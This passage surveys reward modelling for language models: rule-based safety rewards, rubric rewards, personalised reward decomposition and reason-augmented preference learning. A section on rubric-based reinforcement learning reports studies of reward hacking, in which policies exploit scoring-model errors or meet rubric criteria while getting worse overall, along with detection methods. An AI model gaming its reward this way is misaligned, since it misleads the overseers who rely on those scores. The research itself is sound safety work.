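In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) apply the same idea to safety and use the result to train a model. They began with a written policy under which the chatbot should answer harmless requests, briefly refuse requests for criminal advice or hateful content, and decline requests about self-harm with empathy. They then broke the desired behaviour into 21 propositions about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "uses judgmental language" and "contains disallowed content". They had found that language models judge such narrow statements more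 accurately than they rate a response against a long policy.

For each proposition, the scoring model estimates the probability φ that it is true. These estimates enter a sum with the ordinary helpfulness reward:

total reward = helpfulness reward + Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ

The sum also includes the probabilities of five overall classes, such as "ideal" and "disallowed". The system calculates each one by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions. Unlike a sum of separate propositions, this product can express the requirement that an ideal refusal apologise, decline and avoid every listed fault.

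To fit the weights, a language model wrote four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a prompt that calls for refusal, one was an ideal refusal, two were flawed refusals and one contained the forbidden content. The team had requested these traits, so it knew the correct ranking without asking raters. For each pair the loss is

max(0, 1 + total(worse) − total(better))

which is zero once the better response leads by at least 1. Fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 responses, which the team used to refine the wording of the prompts.

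One example is the harmless request "How can I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program. The weights and scores below are invented for illustration.

| Component | Weight | Direct answer | Polite refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Answers the request fully | 2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Refuses | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Contains disallowed content | −4 | 0.1 | 0 |
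| **Total** | | **1.9** | **−1.0** |

The helpfulness reward model scores the refusal slightly higher, perhaps because it is polite, and the propositions correct this mistake. The answer's total is 2.9 higher than the refusal's, so this pair adds nothing to the loss. If the scoring model instead treats "kill" as literal and assigns disallowed content a probability of 0.9, the answer's total drops to −1.3, below the refusal's, and a policy trained on such scores would learn to refuse. The ranking flips once that probability passes about 0.83.

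### Rules compared with human safety ratings

Mu and colleagues trained three policies with reinforcement learning. One used a reward model trained only on helpfulness preferences. Another used an ordinary reward model trained on the helpfulness data and on safety ratings, in which experienced annotators scored four responses to each safety prompt from 1 to 7. The third used the helpfulness reward plus the rules. Members of the research team then judged the responses without knowing which policy had written them. The final column gives the share of responses to 790 unsafe public prompts that Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, labeled safe.

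| Policy's reward | No disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined (F1) | Safe by Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 85.7% |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 98.8% |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 95.2% |

The F1 score combines the first two percentages and is high only when both are. The policy trained with rules had the higher F1 score because it avoided most needless refusals, but the policy trained on human ratings was safer. Which is better depends on how a developer weighs unsafe answers against needless refusals. The difference in needless refusals was smaller on a public set of harmless questions with alarming wording, where the policy trained with rules answered 99.5% and the one trained on human ratings answered 95.5%.

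These results measure how the policies behave, but the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the rule-trained policy had also learned to imitate the synthetic ideal responses before reinforcement learning. In a test on smaller models, this imitation step without the rules improved safety less than the full method did.

The human-ratings policy also depended heavily on how the team collected the data. Its first version refused every harmless request in the evaluation, because only a third of the harmless prompts in the training data included a badly rated refusal. The team added more such refusals and used the corrected version as the baseline. Better human data might narrow the gap further. Rules directly penalize any needless refusal the policy produces during training, so nobody has to anticipate it when building a dataset.

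### Rubrics written for each prompt

The 2024 rules apply to every request of a given type. In more recent work, each prompt has its own list of criteria, called a rubric. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes the criteria from a question and a reference answer. Each criterion has a weight and is labelled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. Essential items include critical facts and safety checks. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers a program can't verify, such as medical advice.

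The usual score is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it as

R = Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

where zⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, a response that meets only the first criterion scores 0.5, and so does one that meets only the other two. If the first criterion is a safety check, the score hides the difference that matters most. Overlapping criteria cause a further distortion, because one quality then counts twice. *CDRRM* (2026) reports that earlier methods for generating rubrics often produce such overlaps.

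Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the fixed points with a model from educational testing. It treats the rubric as an exam and gives each criterion a difficulty b and a discrimination a. A response of quality q then meets the criterion with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−a(q − b)))

A second network predicts a and b from the prompt and the text of the criterion, and the reward is based on what the whole pattern of passes and failures implies about q. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained this way scored 1.7 points higher on medical, scientific and general rubrics than one trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. However, discrimination measures how well a criterion separates good responses from bad ones, and a safety criterion can be very important even if it rarely separates them.

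Such training can be cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a run on 402 prompts, with an average of 7.44 expert-checked criteria each. Scoring cost about $12, and the average score on held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The final score is probably optimistic, since the best of ten checkpoints was chosen on the same held-out prompts, and the training score had begun to fall by the fourth of five passes through the data. Neither this experiment nor Yazdani and colleagues' comparison with GRPO tests a rubric against an ordinary reward model trained on human choices, as the 2024 experiment did.

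### Criteria against both harmful help and needless refusal

A safety rubric that lists only dangers gives full marks to a policy that refuses everything. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) gives a set of criteria that guards against both harmful answers and needless refusals. The judge must first decide what the request really needs, and must count the refusal of a harmless but alarming-sounding request as a failure. It should assess what a response delivers rather than its tone, so a "refusal" that goes on to explain a dangerous method counts as harmful. It should give no credit for length or detail when the detail itself is dangerous, and it should be wary of confident claims that it can't verify.

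These criteria guide a generative reward model, which writes a critique of two responses before choosing the better one. Su and colleagues train separate teacher models for safety, mathematics and code, then train a student to write critiques to which the teachers assign high probability. Only the teachers are given the criteria, so the student has to learn to apply them without being shown them. Adding the criteria raised average accuracy over 12 benchmark subsets by 1.7 points, with the largest gain in safety. Critiques also grew from about 3,500 tokens to 4,400, so longer reasoning may account for some of the improvement.

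In one example from the paper, the prompt is a request for the best way of "destroying my opponent in chess". One response refuses and recommends sportsmanship, while the other gives brief advice about controlling the centre and attacking. A reward model trained on all three subjects at once preferred the refusal, and RM-OPD preferred the advice. The example illustrates the intended judgement but doesn't isolate the effect of the criteria, because the two models were also trained differently. The criteria produce one overall choice instead of separate scores, so a developer can't reweight them afterwards. Su and colleagues did not use RM-OPD to train a policy.

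### Reusing the wording

A written component looks easy to reuse because a developer can copy its text into another system unchanged, and there is some evidence that this works. Mu and colleagues added the rules to two other reward models that had made policies too cautious, one trained on the human safety ratings and one on outdated safety data. Needless refusals fell by about 16 and 10 percentage points, respectively. The weights depend on the reward model, so they need refitting when it changes, but the propositions can stay the same.

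Even an accurate score may need a different weight on a new kind of request. A reply about self-harm must encourage the user to seek professional help, for example, but a refusal to give criminal advice should not. The system therefore must classify the request before applying the rules. Human labels agreed with only 85% of OpenAI's automatic "harmless" labels. A baseline that *RUBAS* (2026) uses for agents that operate software tools also depends on this classification. It rewards using a tool for a benign request, using only safe tools for a sensitive one, and refusing without using any tool for a harmful one.

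The score can also change with the scoring model. Mu and colleagues had scoring models of four sizes judge the same propositions and compared the models' answers with their own labels.

| Proposition | Extra small | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States an inability to comply | 5.6% | 94.4% | 29.1% | 98.3% |
| Adds content beyond a brief refusal | 91.7% | 8.2% | 10.1% | 88.8% |
| Contains disallowed content | 7.4% | 92.5% | 92.9% | 96.9% |
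| Average over all propositions | 43.8% | 68.1% | 74.8% | 93.6% |

Accuracy can be misleading for disallowed content. The extra-small and small models' accuracies add up to almost exactly 100%, as they would if one model always answered yes and the other always answered no. If so, only about 7% of the responses contained disallowed content, and a model that never detected any would still be right about 93% of the time. For a rare harm, the share of harmful responses that the scoring model catches is a more useful measure.

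These errors affected the trained policies, which were about as safe with smaller scoring models but refused needlessly more often. On harmless requests, the reward built on the extra-small model ranked a flawed response above the ideal one in 33% of comparisons, compared with 1.5% for the largest model.

Further training can also change how a model applies the same instructions. In Su and colleagues' experiments, a model's accuracy on the safety pairs in RewardBench fell from 71.9% to 68.9% after training only on mathematics comparisons, and to 68.0% after training only on code. Paraphrasing the questions seems to matter less, at least for overall quality. When Go and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reword their questions, the win rate with Flan-T5-XL was 72%, within the margin of error of the original 74%.

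None of these tests keeps the wording and the scoring model fixed while changing the task. Such a test would apply a proposition such as "contains disallowed content" to conversations and then to computer code, and compare the model's answers with people's in each case. Go and colleagues came closest, since they used the same questions for assistant replies and forum posts, changing only the introduction. But they fitted new weights for each dataset and didn't check the individual scores against human ratings.

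### Satisfying the rubric without the intent

A policy can gain reward when the scoring model wrongly judges that a response meets a criterion. It can also meet every criterion and still get worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two problems by also training with a strong scoring model, which makes fewer mistakes in judging whether criteria are met.

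In a medical experiment with a strong scoring model, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compared the trained policy with the policy before training. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Judges of the same class that assessed the responses as a whole, without the rubric, preferred the original policy on 78.4%. The paper attributes this reversal to qualities that a rubric can leave out, such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness. A stronger scoring model reduced the preference for the original policy but did not remove it. All the judges were language models, so the experiment doesn't establish how doctors would judge the responses.

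The effect of scoring errors is easier to study when the errors are known. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a test environment that builds a known bias into the scoring model, so researchers can see when a policy begins to exploit it. The paper also introduces an automated method for detecting such exploitation from the policy's responses during training.

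*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) aims to make the reward harder to exploit. It uses a program to check criteria wherever possible, shows the scoring model only the context it needs for each judgement, and keeps different rewards distinct when combining them. A program can reliably detect repetition or a switch of language, but deciding whether an answer gives dangerous help usually requires understanding the request, so safety criteria will often still depend on the scoring model.

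## Components learned from comparisons without attribute labels

Ratings and written questions both require someone to name the attributes in advance. Plain comparisons are cheaper and far more plentiful, so several research groups have tried to find the components in those. One method is to look for patterns in how the two responses in a pair differ, and another is to use disagreements between raters. With either, a developer can fit the reward to a new user from a few dozen comparisons or fewer. But the resulting components have no settled meaning, which makes it hard to pick out the safety component and reuse it.

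### Directions in the differences between responses

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduce Decomposed Reward Models. They freeze a trained network and use its embedding h(x, y), the list of numbers that an ordinary reward head turns into a score. In the smallest network they tried, the list has 2,048 numbers. For each of 550,000 comparisons, they subtract the embedding of the rejected response from that of the chosen one:

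z = h(x, chosen) − h(x, rejected)

A head with coefficients v gives the chosen response a lead of v · z, so every possible head corresponds to a direction in the space of differences. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to summarise data, finds the direction along which the differences vary most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix Σ of the differences:

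Σvᵢ = sᵢvᵢ

where sᵢ is the variance along direction vᵢ. Each direction becomes a head with the score cᵢ(x, y) = vᵢ · h(x, y). If v solves the equation, so does −v, and PCA gives no reason to prefer either. Luo and colleagues therefore keep both versions of the first 50 directions, which makes 100 heads.

People's choices have little influence on these directions. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns z into −z, which leaves the products of z with itself that make up the covariance unchanged. The choices enter only through the average of z, which PCA subtracts. PCA therefore finds common ways in which paired responses differ, whether or not people care about those differences. Luo and colleagues justify the method with an approximation in which the best preference direction is an eigenvector of Σ, and they acknowledge that the link is not exact. The approximation also assumes that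 the average of z is zero, which removes the only term that depends on which response was chosen.

Preferences matter much more in the adaptation step. A new user supplies a few comparisons, and the system calculates each head's average Bradley-Terry loss Lᵢ on them. The head's weight is

kᵢ = e^(−Lᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(−Lⱼ)

and the user's reward is the weighted sum of all the heads. Suppose one head gives the user's choice a lead of 1 in every comparison. Its loss is 0.31, while the loss of its reversed copy is 1.31, so the original gets about 2.7 times the weight. If a head is wrong as often as it is right, by the same margin, the two copies get equal weights and cancel out.

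In the experiments, the "users" were categories of two benchmarks, RewardBench and RPR. RPR covers preferences such as humour and scientific rigour. For each category tested, the team adapted the PCA heads using comparisons from that same category, 15 for RewardBench and five for RPR. The single-head baseline was trained on the full dataset but not adapted. A second baseline adapted 100 random directions in the same way as the PCA heads. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

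| Embeddings from | Heads | RewardBench | RewardBench safety | RPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B reward model | Single | 73.3 | 75.9 | 71.4 |
| | Random, adapted | 78.7 | 80.0 | 84.8 |
| | PCA, adapted | 81.4 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Llama3-8B reward model | Single | 87.1 | 89.1 | 84.4 |
| | Random, adapted | 85.7 | 90.3 | 82.3 |
| | PCA, adapted | 88.5 | 88.5 | 93.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B language model | Single | 75.9 | 69.9 | 74.6 |
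| | Random, adapted | 77.0 | 75.3 | 63.0 |
| | PCA, adapted | 83.0 | 78.6 | 79.6 |

The random heads show how much adaptation achieves without PCA. With the Gemma-2B reward model, they account for 13 of the 19 points that PCA gains over a single head on RPR. PCA beats random heads in every overall comparison, so its directions are useful, but its gain over a single head overstates their contribution. The paper's text says that PCA beat the single head by 7.8% and 26% when the embeddings came from a language model. According to its table, those are the gains over random heads, and the gains over the single head are about 9% and 7%.

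### Components that explain disagreement between raters

The Reward-Feature Model of Barreto and colleagues needs to know which rater made each choice, though not who the rater is. One network calculates a list of components c(x, y) for everybody, and each rater u has a separate list of weights:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · c(x, y)

Training adjusts the network and all the raters' weights together, using the Bradley-Terry loss. If one rater keeps choosing long answers and another keeps choosing short ones, an ordinary reward model has to average their preferences. The Reward-Feature Model can fit both by learning a component for length and giving it opposite weights for the two raters.

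For a new user, the developer freezes the network and fits only a new list of weights, using the same loss. This is logistic regression with one unknown per component, which standard methods solve reliably. The main experiments used 32 components, 60 simulated raters and 500 new simulated users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 properties of the text. The table shows how accurately the model predicted the new users' choices.

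| Comparisons from the new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |
| Ordinary reward model, no adaptation | 62.6% |

With five comparisons or fewer, the ordinary model worked better for the new users. Ten comparisons were enough to outperform it, and 30 gave most of the eventual gain, although the 99% confidence interval at 30 is wide (about ±8 points).

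Barreto and colleagues also refitted the last layer of the ordinary reward model for each user. With ten comparisons this reached only 62.9%, and they conclude that components learned without distinguishing raters can't capture how raters differ. That may be right, but the refitted layer was also at a disadvantage because it had to learn 1,024 weights, rather than 32, from those ten comparisons.

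In another test, publicly available reward models took the place of users. The team trained on all but one of them and used 50 comparisons to adapt to the one left out. The Reward-Feature Model matched or beat the ordinary model in most cases. The simulated users were trained on real people's choices, so their preferences are more realistic than a preference for adverbs. However, the team kept only examples on which at least three of the eight or ten simulated users disagreed with the majority, which would exclude most examples that reflect a safety rule everyone shares.

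### More examples or more raters

Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between a model's average loss on the training data and its average loss on the whole population of users. Adding comparisons from the same raters narrows the gap only to a certain point, because even perfect knowledge of 60 people leaves uncertainty about everyone else. Adding raters narrows it towards zero, however few comparisons each one supplies. With m raters and n comparisons from each, the main part of the bound is

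√(2g(W/n + B) / m)

W is how much the loss varies within one rater's comparisons, B is how much the average loss varies between raters, and g depends only on the confidence required. Quadrupling the number of raters halves this quantity, while quadrupling the comparisons per rater reduces W/n but not B.

For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each one comes from a different rater. Collecting data that way would train this model poorly, since one comparison reveals almost nothing about a person's 32 weights. The bound limits only the gap between two losses, so both could still be high. Still, it suggests that once a team has a reasonable number of comparisons from each person, it should recruit more people.

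The proof assumes that the raters are a random sample of the users and that the prompts come from the same source in training and use. It therefore gives no guarantee for a new task or a changed safety rule.

### Results with real raters

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) independently proposes nearly the same model, called low-rank reward modelling. "Low-rank" means that a few components, here 2 to 50, can describe every user's reward. The main difference is that a user's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The components are linear functions of frozen embeddings from an existing reward model, and the single-score baseline is one head trained on the same embeddings. The table gives accuracy for users who supplied no training data.

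| Data | New users | Comparisons from each | Single score | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, conversations with chatbots | 643 people | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 20 annotators | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PersonalLLM | 1,000 simulated users | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |

The PRISM result is the most impressive, since the dataset covers people from 75 countries and each new user supplied only about four comparisons. The gain on Reddit summaries was much smaller despite many more comparisons, perhaps because the annotators, who were all judging summaries, disagreed less. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) reports similar benefits from the same kind of model. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, the model improved on a single reward by 10 to 15% in AUC-ROC, which measures how well scores separate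 preferred responses from rejected ones.

These results measure how well a reward predicts choices. Checking whether people like what a personalised policy writes is harder because, as Bose and colleagues point out, the original raters are not available to judge new responses. On PRISM, Shenfeld and colleagues did compare responses optimised for each user and found win rates about 10% better than with a single reward.

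### Why the components have no unique meaning

Doubling a component and halving its weight leaves every prediction unchanged, and so does mixing the components together if the weights change to match. Take any invertible matrix M, meaning one that mixes the components in a way that can be undone. Replace the components c with c′ = Mc, and the weights w with w′ = (Mᵀ)⁻¹w. Then

w′ · c′ = wᵀM⁻¹Mc = w · c

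Every response keeps the same score for every rater, so the predicted choices, the training loss and the accuracy on any benchmark also stay the same. Collecting more comparisons or recruiting more raters therefore can't determine which set of components is right.

In an example with two components, response A scores 2 for help and 0 for safety, and response B scores 1 for each. One rater weights help and safety equally, and another gives safety twice as much weight as help. The second column of the table describes the same preferences with a different pair of components, keeping help but replacing safety with the sum of help and safety.

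| | Help; safety | Help; help + safety |
|---|---|---|
| Components of A | 2; 0 | 2; 2 |
| Components of B | 1; 1 | 1; 2 |
| First rater's weights | 1; 1 | 0; 1 |
| Second rater's weights | 1; 2 | −1; 2 |
| First rater's totals for A and B | 2; 2 | 2; 2 |
| Second rater's totals for A and B | 2; 3 | 2; 3 |

Training could produce either column. If it produced the right-hand column, a developer might notice that the second component has a large weight for the safety-minded rater and reuse that component as a safety score. A and B would then get the same safety score, even though B is safer.

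*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) states that, for models of this type in general, the data can determine each user's reward and the set of all rewards that the components can form together, but not the individual components. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for rewards with several objectives. Sufficiently varied comparisons determine the sum of the objectives, but they determine how the objectives conflict only up to scale and, with two objectives, up to swapping their labels. With three or more, infinitely many rotations and reflections fit the comparisons equally well.

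A rule shared by all users is ambiguous in another way. Suppose each passenger's reward for a self-driving car is safety plus some multiple of speed, and three passengers have multiples of 1, 2 and 3. A model could describe them just as well with a shared component equal to safety plus twice the speed, and personal multiples of speed of −1, 0 and 1. The shared component then rewards driving fast. Requiring it to have the same weight for all users doesn't help, because both descriptions already meet that requirement. The single reward that Lin and Brown trained on mixed preferences had a similar fault.

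*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) concludes that more varied raters help only if they differ along directions that can change which response the system recommends, and that demographic variety alone does not guarantee such differences. In the car example, the passengers differ about speed but not about safety, so their choices reveal the speed component much more clearly than the safety component.

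LoRe's restriction on the weights rules out some of the alternatives, including the right-hand column of the table, which has a negative weight, but it generally leaves more than one. If one user has weights of 0.3 and 0.7 on two components and another has 0.7 and 0.3, a model could represent the same rewards by making each user's whole reward a component, with weights of 1 and 0 for the first user and 0 and 1 for the second. Determining what the components mean requires other information, such as attribute ratings or the reasons that raters give for their choices.

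### What right angles do and do not fix

PCA removes some of this freedom by requiring its directions to be at right angles, have length 1 and come in order of variance. As long as no two directions have equal variance, teams that use the same embeddings and data will get the same heads, apart from their signs, but this doesn't ensure that the heads are meaningful.

Suppose an embedding has only two coordinates, helpfulness and safety, and the differences between paired responses have equal variance on both. If the more helpful response also tends to be the safer one, the first PCA direction is helpfulness plus safety, and the second is helpfulness minus safety. Neither direction measures safety alone, even though one of the original coordinates does. The result is the same whether raters care a great deal about safety or ignore it.

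The score differences that PCA heads assign to the training pairs are uncorrelated from one head to another. Attributes that people name are often correlated, as helpfulness and correctness ratings are in HelpSteer2, and no two PCA heads could reproduce that pair of ratings. The orthogonal directions that PCA finds also depend on how the network scales its embeddings. Doubling one coordinate would change the directions even though the responses and raters stayed the same, and so would using a different base network.

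### Evidence for a safety component

To name the heads, Luo and colleagues scored the first 100 PCA heads on each benchmark category and recorded which did best. For some preferences, the best head did much better than the single trained head. With the Gemma-2B reward model, one head reached 96.4% on humour, compared with 69.0% for the trained head. Picking the best of 100 inflates the score somewhat. With about 80 pairs per category, the best of 100 heads with chance-level accuracy would score around 64%. The humour result is far above that, so the head did capture something related to humour. The same head was also among the best for user-friendliness.

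No comparable head emerged for safety. With the Gemma-2B reward model, two heads tied for the best safety score at 74.5%, slightly below the single head's 75.9%. With the Llama3-8B reward model, the best head reached 88.6%, against 86.8% for the single head in that test. But that head, the first PCA direction, also scored best on RewardBench overall, ordinary chat, reasoning and scientific rigour, so it is better described as a general quality score.

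Adaptation doesn't reveal a safety component either. The weights fitted to the safety comparisons were spread fairly evenly across the heads. After adaptation, random heads scored about two points higher on safety than PCA heads on both reward models. These differences are smaller than the variation between draws of the 15 comparisons, so they don't show that random heads are better, but they also don't support the idea that PCA isolates safety. With the Gemma-2-9B language model, PCA heads scored about three points higher on safety than random heads.

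A convincing test would choose a head using one kind of safety problem, such as requests for criminal advice, then freeze it and measure its accuracy on another, such as requests for dangerous code. Luo and colleagues instead named each head from its scores on a benchmark and used the same benchmark as evidence for the name. They say they did not examine the heads by hand. Neither Barreto and colleagues nor Bose and colleagues tested safety.

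Barreto and colleagues suggest adding hand-written components for agreed standards, such as safety, to the learned ones. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, had already tried a similar mixture in a driving simulator. They started with four hand-written components, for staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions, and trained a small network to add a fifth for each of 15 drivers. Each driver made 100 comparisons for training and validation, and 75 for testing. The fifth component improved predictions for 14 of the drivers, by 2% to 21%.

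The team worked out what the new component measured by plotting its value after training. For the first driver, it fell when the car came close to another vehicle or left the lanes, and rose when the car drove straight ahead. It therefore combined several concerns, including collision avoidance, which already had a component. A hand-written component keeps its meaning in such a model, but its weight doesn't. If s is the hand-written safety score and f is a learned component, then

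w₁s + w₂f = (w₁ − aw₂)s + w₂(f + as)

for any number a. The learned component can take over part of the safety score, and the weight on s then no longer shows how much the driver cares about safety. A developer who copied only s and its weight into a new system could end up with too weak a penalty.

### New users and new tasks

All these experiments test adaptation to new users, in which only the weights change. They don't test whether a safety component stays accurate on a new task.

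Adaptation can weaken safety. If a new user's comparisons all concern harmless requests, the two responses in each pair are about equally safe, so the data do not determine the weight on safety. The fitting procedure may leave that weight at an arbitrary starting value or shrink it towards zero. If the user prefers the riskier response a few times, the weight can become negative in any model that allows negative weights. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight personalisation methods on three datasets and found that personalisation can introduce up to 20% safety misalignment.

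One precaution is to keep safety out of the personal weights. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which proposes another way to personalise reward models, suggests that a shared safety model could filter or constrain the output for every user, but does not test this. Barreto and colleagues point to a different safeguard, which is to use the personalised reward only to pick among responses that a language model has already written. If all of those responses are acceptable, even a badly fitted reward can't select a dangerous one. This protection comes from the language model, so it would be lost if the developer trained that model on the personalised reward.

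## Using stated reasons to separate the parts of a preference

Comparisons alone can't determine what a reward's components mean, but people often know why they preferred one behaviour to another. If someone adds "it avoids collisions", that reason identifies the component that decided the choice. Without reasons, the learner has to look for a shared safety component in many users' choices, as Lin and Brown do.

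*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to hold toys. Every comparison involves a large red box and a small blue one, and people always prefer the trajectory in which the arm takes the large red one. A reward model that scores redness and one that scores size both fit these choices perfectly. If the arm later meets a large blue box and a small red one, the model that scores redness favours the wrong box. The stated reason "the box is larger" fits only the model that scores size.

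Researchers call this mistake causal confusion, in which the model relies on a feature that merely coincides with the cause of a choice. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a case from CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. An agent can learn to run right instead of getting the coin, and the difference shows only when the coin is somewhere else. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that irrelevant features, errors in the stated preferences and an incomplete view of the situation can make the problem worse. They also found that training a policy on a misidentified reward tended to cause overoptimisation.

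### Questions about individual features

One remedy is to ask about features directly. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people which of two mushrooms they prefer overall, which they prefer on each feature (such as colour or smell), and which features mattered to the overall choice. The training loss is a weighted average of the usual Bradley-Terry loss on whole mushrooms and the same loss on individual features.

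The method also treats any feature the person doesn't mention as irrelevant to that choice. Suppose each mushroom has two features, and the first is its poison content. Someone prefers (0, 1) to (10, 2) and mentions only the poison. The learner swaps the second feature between the two mushrooms and adds a comparison in which (0, 2) beats (10, 1). The same step would create the missing case for the toy boxes, in which a large blue box beats a small red one. If two mushrooms differ on six features and the person mentions one, there are up to 31 such swaps.

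In simulations and in a study with 36 people, the full method learned more accurate rewards than plain comparisons from the same number of examples, especially when only a few features mattered. Participants who gave reasons did not report significantly more frustration or take significantly longer, but with 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Participants worked from reward formulas the researchers gave them, so the study doesn't show how well people can explain their own preferences.

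The method needs a list of features whose values can be swapped. Swapping is easy with mushrooms but hard with text, where, as Peng and colleagues point out, nobody can simply exchange the toxicity of two responses. The method can also be wrong about features a person doesn't mention. Someone who says "it was faster" may have noticed a small difference in safety and thought it too minor to mention, but the swapped comparison treats that difference as irrelevant.

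### ReCouPLe

Hwang and colleagues' method, ReCouPLe, accepts reasons as ordinary sentences and needs no list of features. A frozen language model turns the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. A trainable encoder turns the trajectory into a vector φ of the same dimension, and the reward is the dot product φ · θ.

ReCouPLe then splits φ into the part that points along the reason and the part at right angles to it:

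φ∥ = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ  and  φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

Multiplying each part by θ gives a reason-aligned score r∥ and a remainder score r⊥, which add up to the total reward. Suppose a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B because A avoids collisions. Let the task vector be (1, 1) and the reason vector (1, 0).

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory vector | (3, 1) | (1, 4) |
| Part along the reason | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
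| Remainder | (0, 1) | (0, 4) |
| Reason-aligned score | 3 | 1 |
| Remainder score | 1 | 4 |
| Total score | 4 | 5 |

B has the higher total, 5 to 4, so an ordinary reward model would give A a 27% chance of being preferred. Training would correct this by changing whatever raises A's total relative to B's, including features unrelated to collisions. A already has the higher reason-aligned score, 3 to 1. ReCouPLe's losses train that score to account for the choice and limit what the remainder can contribute.

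The reason loss is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to r∥ alone. A's lead of 2 gives it an 88% chance of being preferred, so the loss is 0.13. A second loss, which has two versions, restricts the remainder.

The equality variant, ReCouPLe-EC, uses

(r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))²

which is (1 − 4)² = 9 in the example. Training therefore pushes the two remainder scores towards each other until they say nothing about which trajectory won.

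The inequality variant, ReCouPLe-IC, lets the remainders differ but favours a larger lead in the aligned score. If Δ∥ and Δ⊥ are the preferred trajectory's leads in the two scores, the loss is

−log[1 / (1 + e^(−(Δ∥ − Δ⊥)))] + the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the total

Here Δ∥ is 2 and Δ⊥ is −3, so the first term is 0.007. The second is 1.31 because the total is still higher for B. This variant would therefore mainly correct the total, while the equality variant would mainly remove the difference in the remainder.

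A third loss penalizes the aligned score's share of the reward, |r∥| / (|r∥| + |r⊥|), when it exceeds a set fraction α. A's share is 0.75, so with α = 0.5 the penalty would be 0.25. Without this loss, the encoder could put the whole reward along the reason and lose other information about the task. The complete objective is the reason loss plus a weighted sum of the other two losses.

Hwang and colleagues recommend the equality variant when a few recurring reasons explain most choices and little else differs between the trajectories. The inequality variant should suit more varied data, where two trajectories may also differ in important ways that did not decide the choice.

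Substituting the projection into the reward shows a limitation:

r∥ = (φ · ψ)(ψ · θ) / |ψ|²

The aligned score depends on how closely the reason's vector matches the task's. If the two were perpendicular, r∥ would be zero for every trajectory, and the model could learn nothing from the reason loss. Two sentences rarely have exactly perpendicular vectors, but "avoids collisions" will count for more under some task descriptions than others, and the difference will be unrelated to how dangerous a collision is. A developer who wants to reuse a safety component would have to check its scale on each new task.

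### Swapped colours

To test for causal confusion, Hwang and colleagues built four tasks in ManiSkill, a robot simulator. A robot arm had to pick up, place, push or pull the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red for picking and pulling and always blue for placing and pushing. They swapped the colours for the test. Each task had 1,000 comparisons, and the stated reason was always that the cube was larger.

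The table gives accuracy in per cent after the swap. Models in the first row were trained on one task, and the others on two. The first two columns come from models that received each cube's size, colour and position as numbers. The last column comes from a version that used camera images and paired picking with pushing. "Reasons as an extra loss" adapts Peng and colleagues' method. It rewards agreement with the reason but doesn't restrict the remainder.

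| Reward model | Pick | Place | Pick, from images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 54.0 | 83.0 | 16.7 |
| Two tasks, no reasons | 60.0 | 82.0 | 16.7 |
| Two tasks, reasons as an extra loss | 62.0 | 80.0 | 29.0 |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 82.0 | 94.0 | 70.7 |
| ReCouPLe, inequality | 63.3 | 80.7 | 43.3 |

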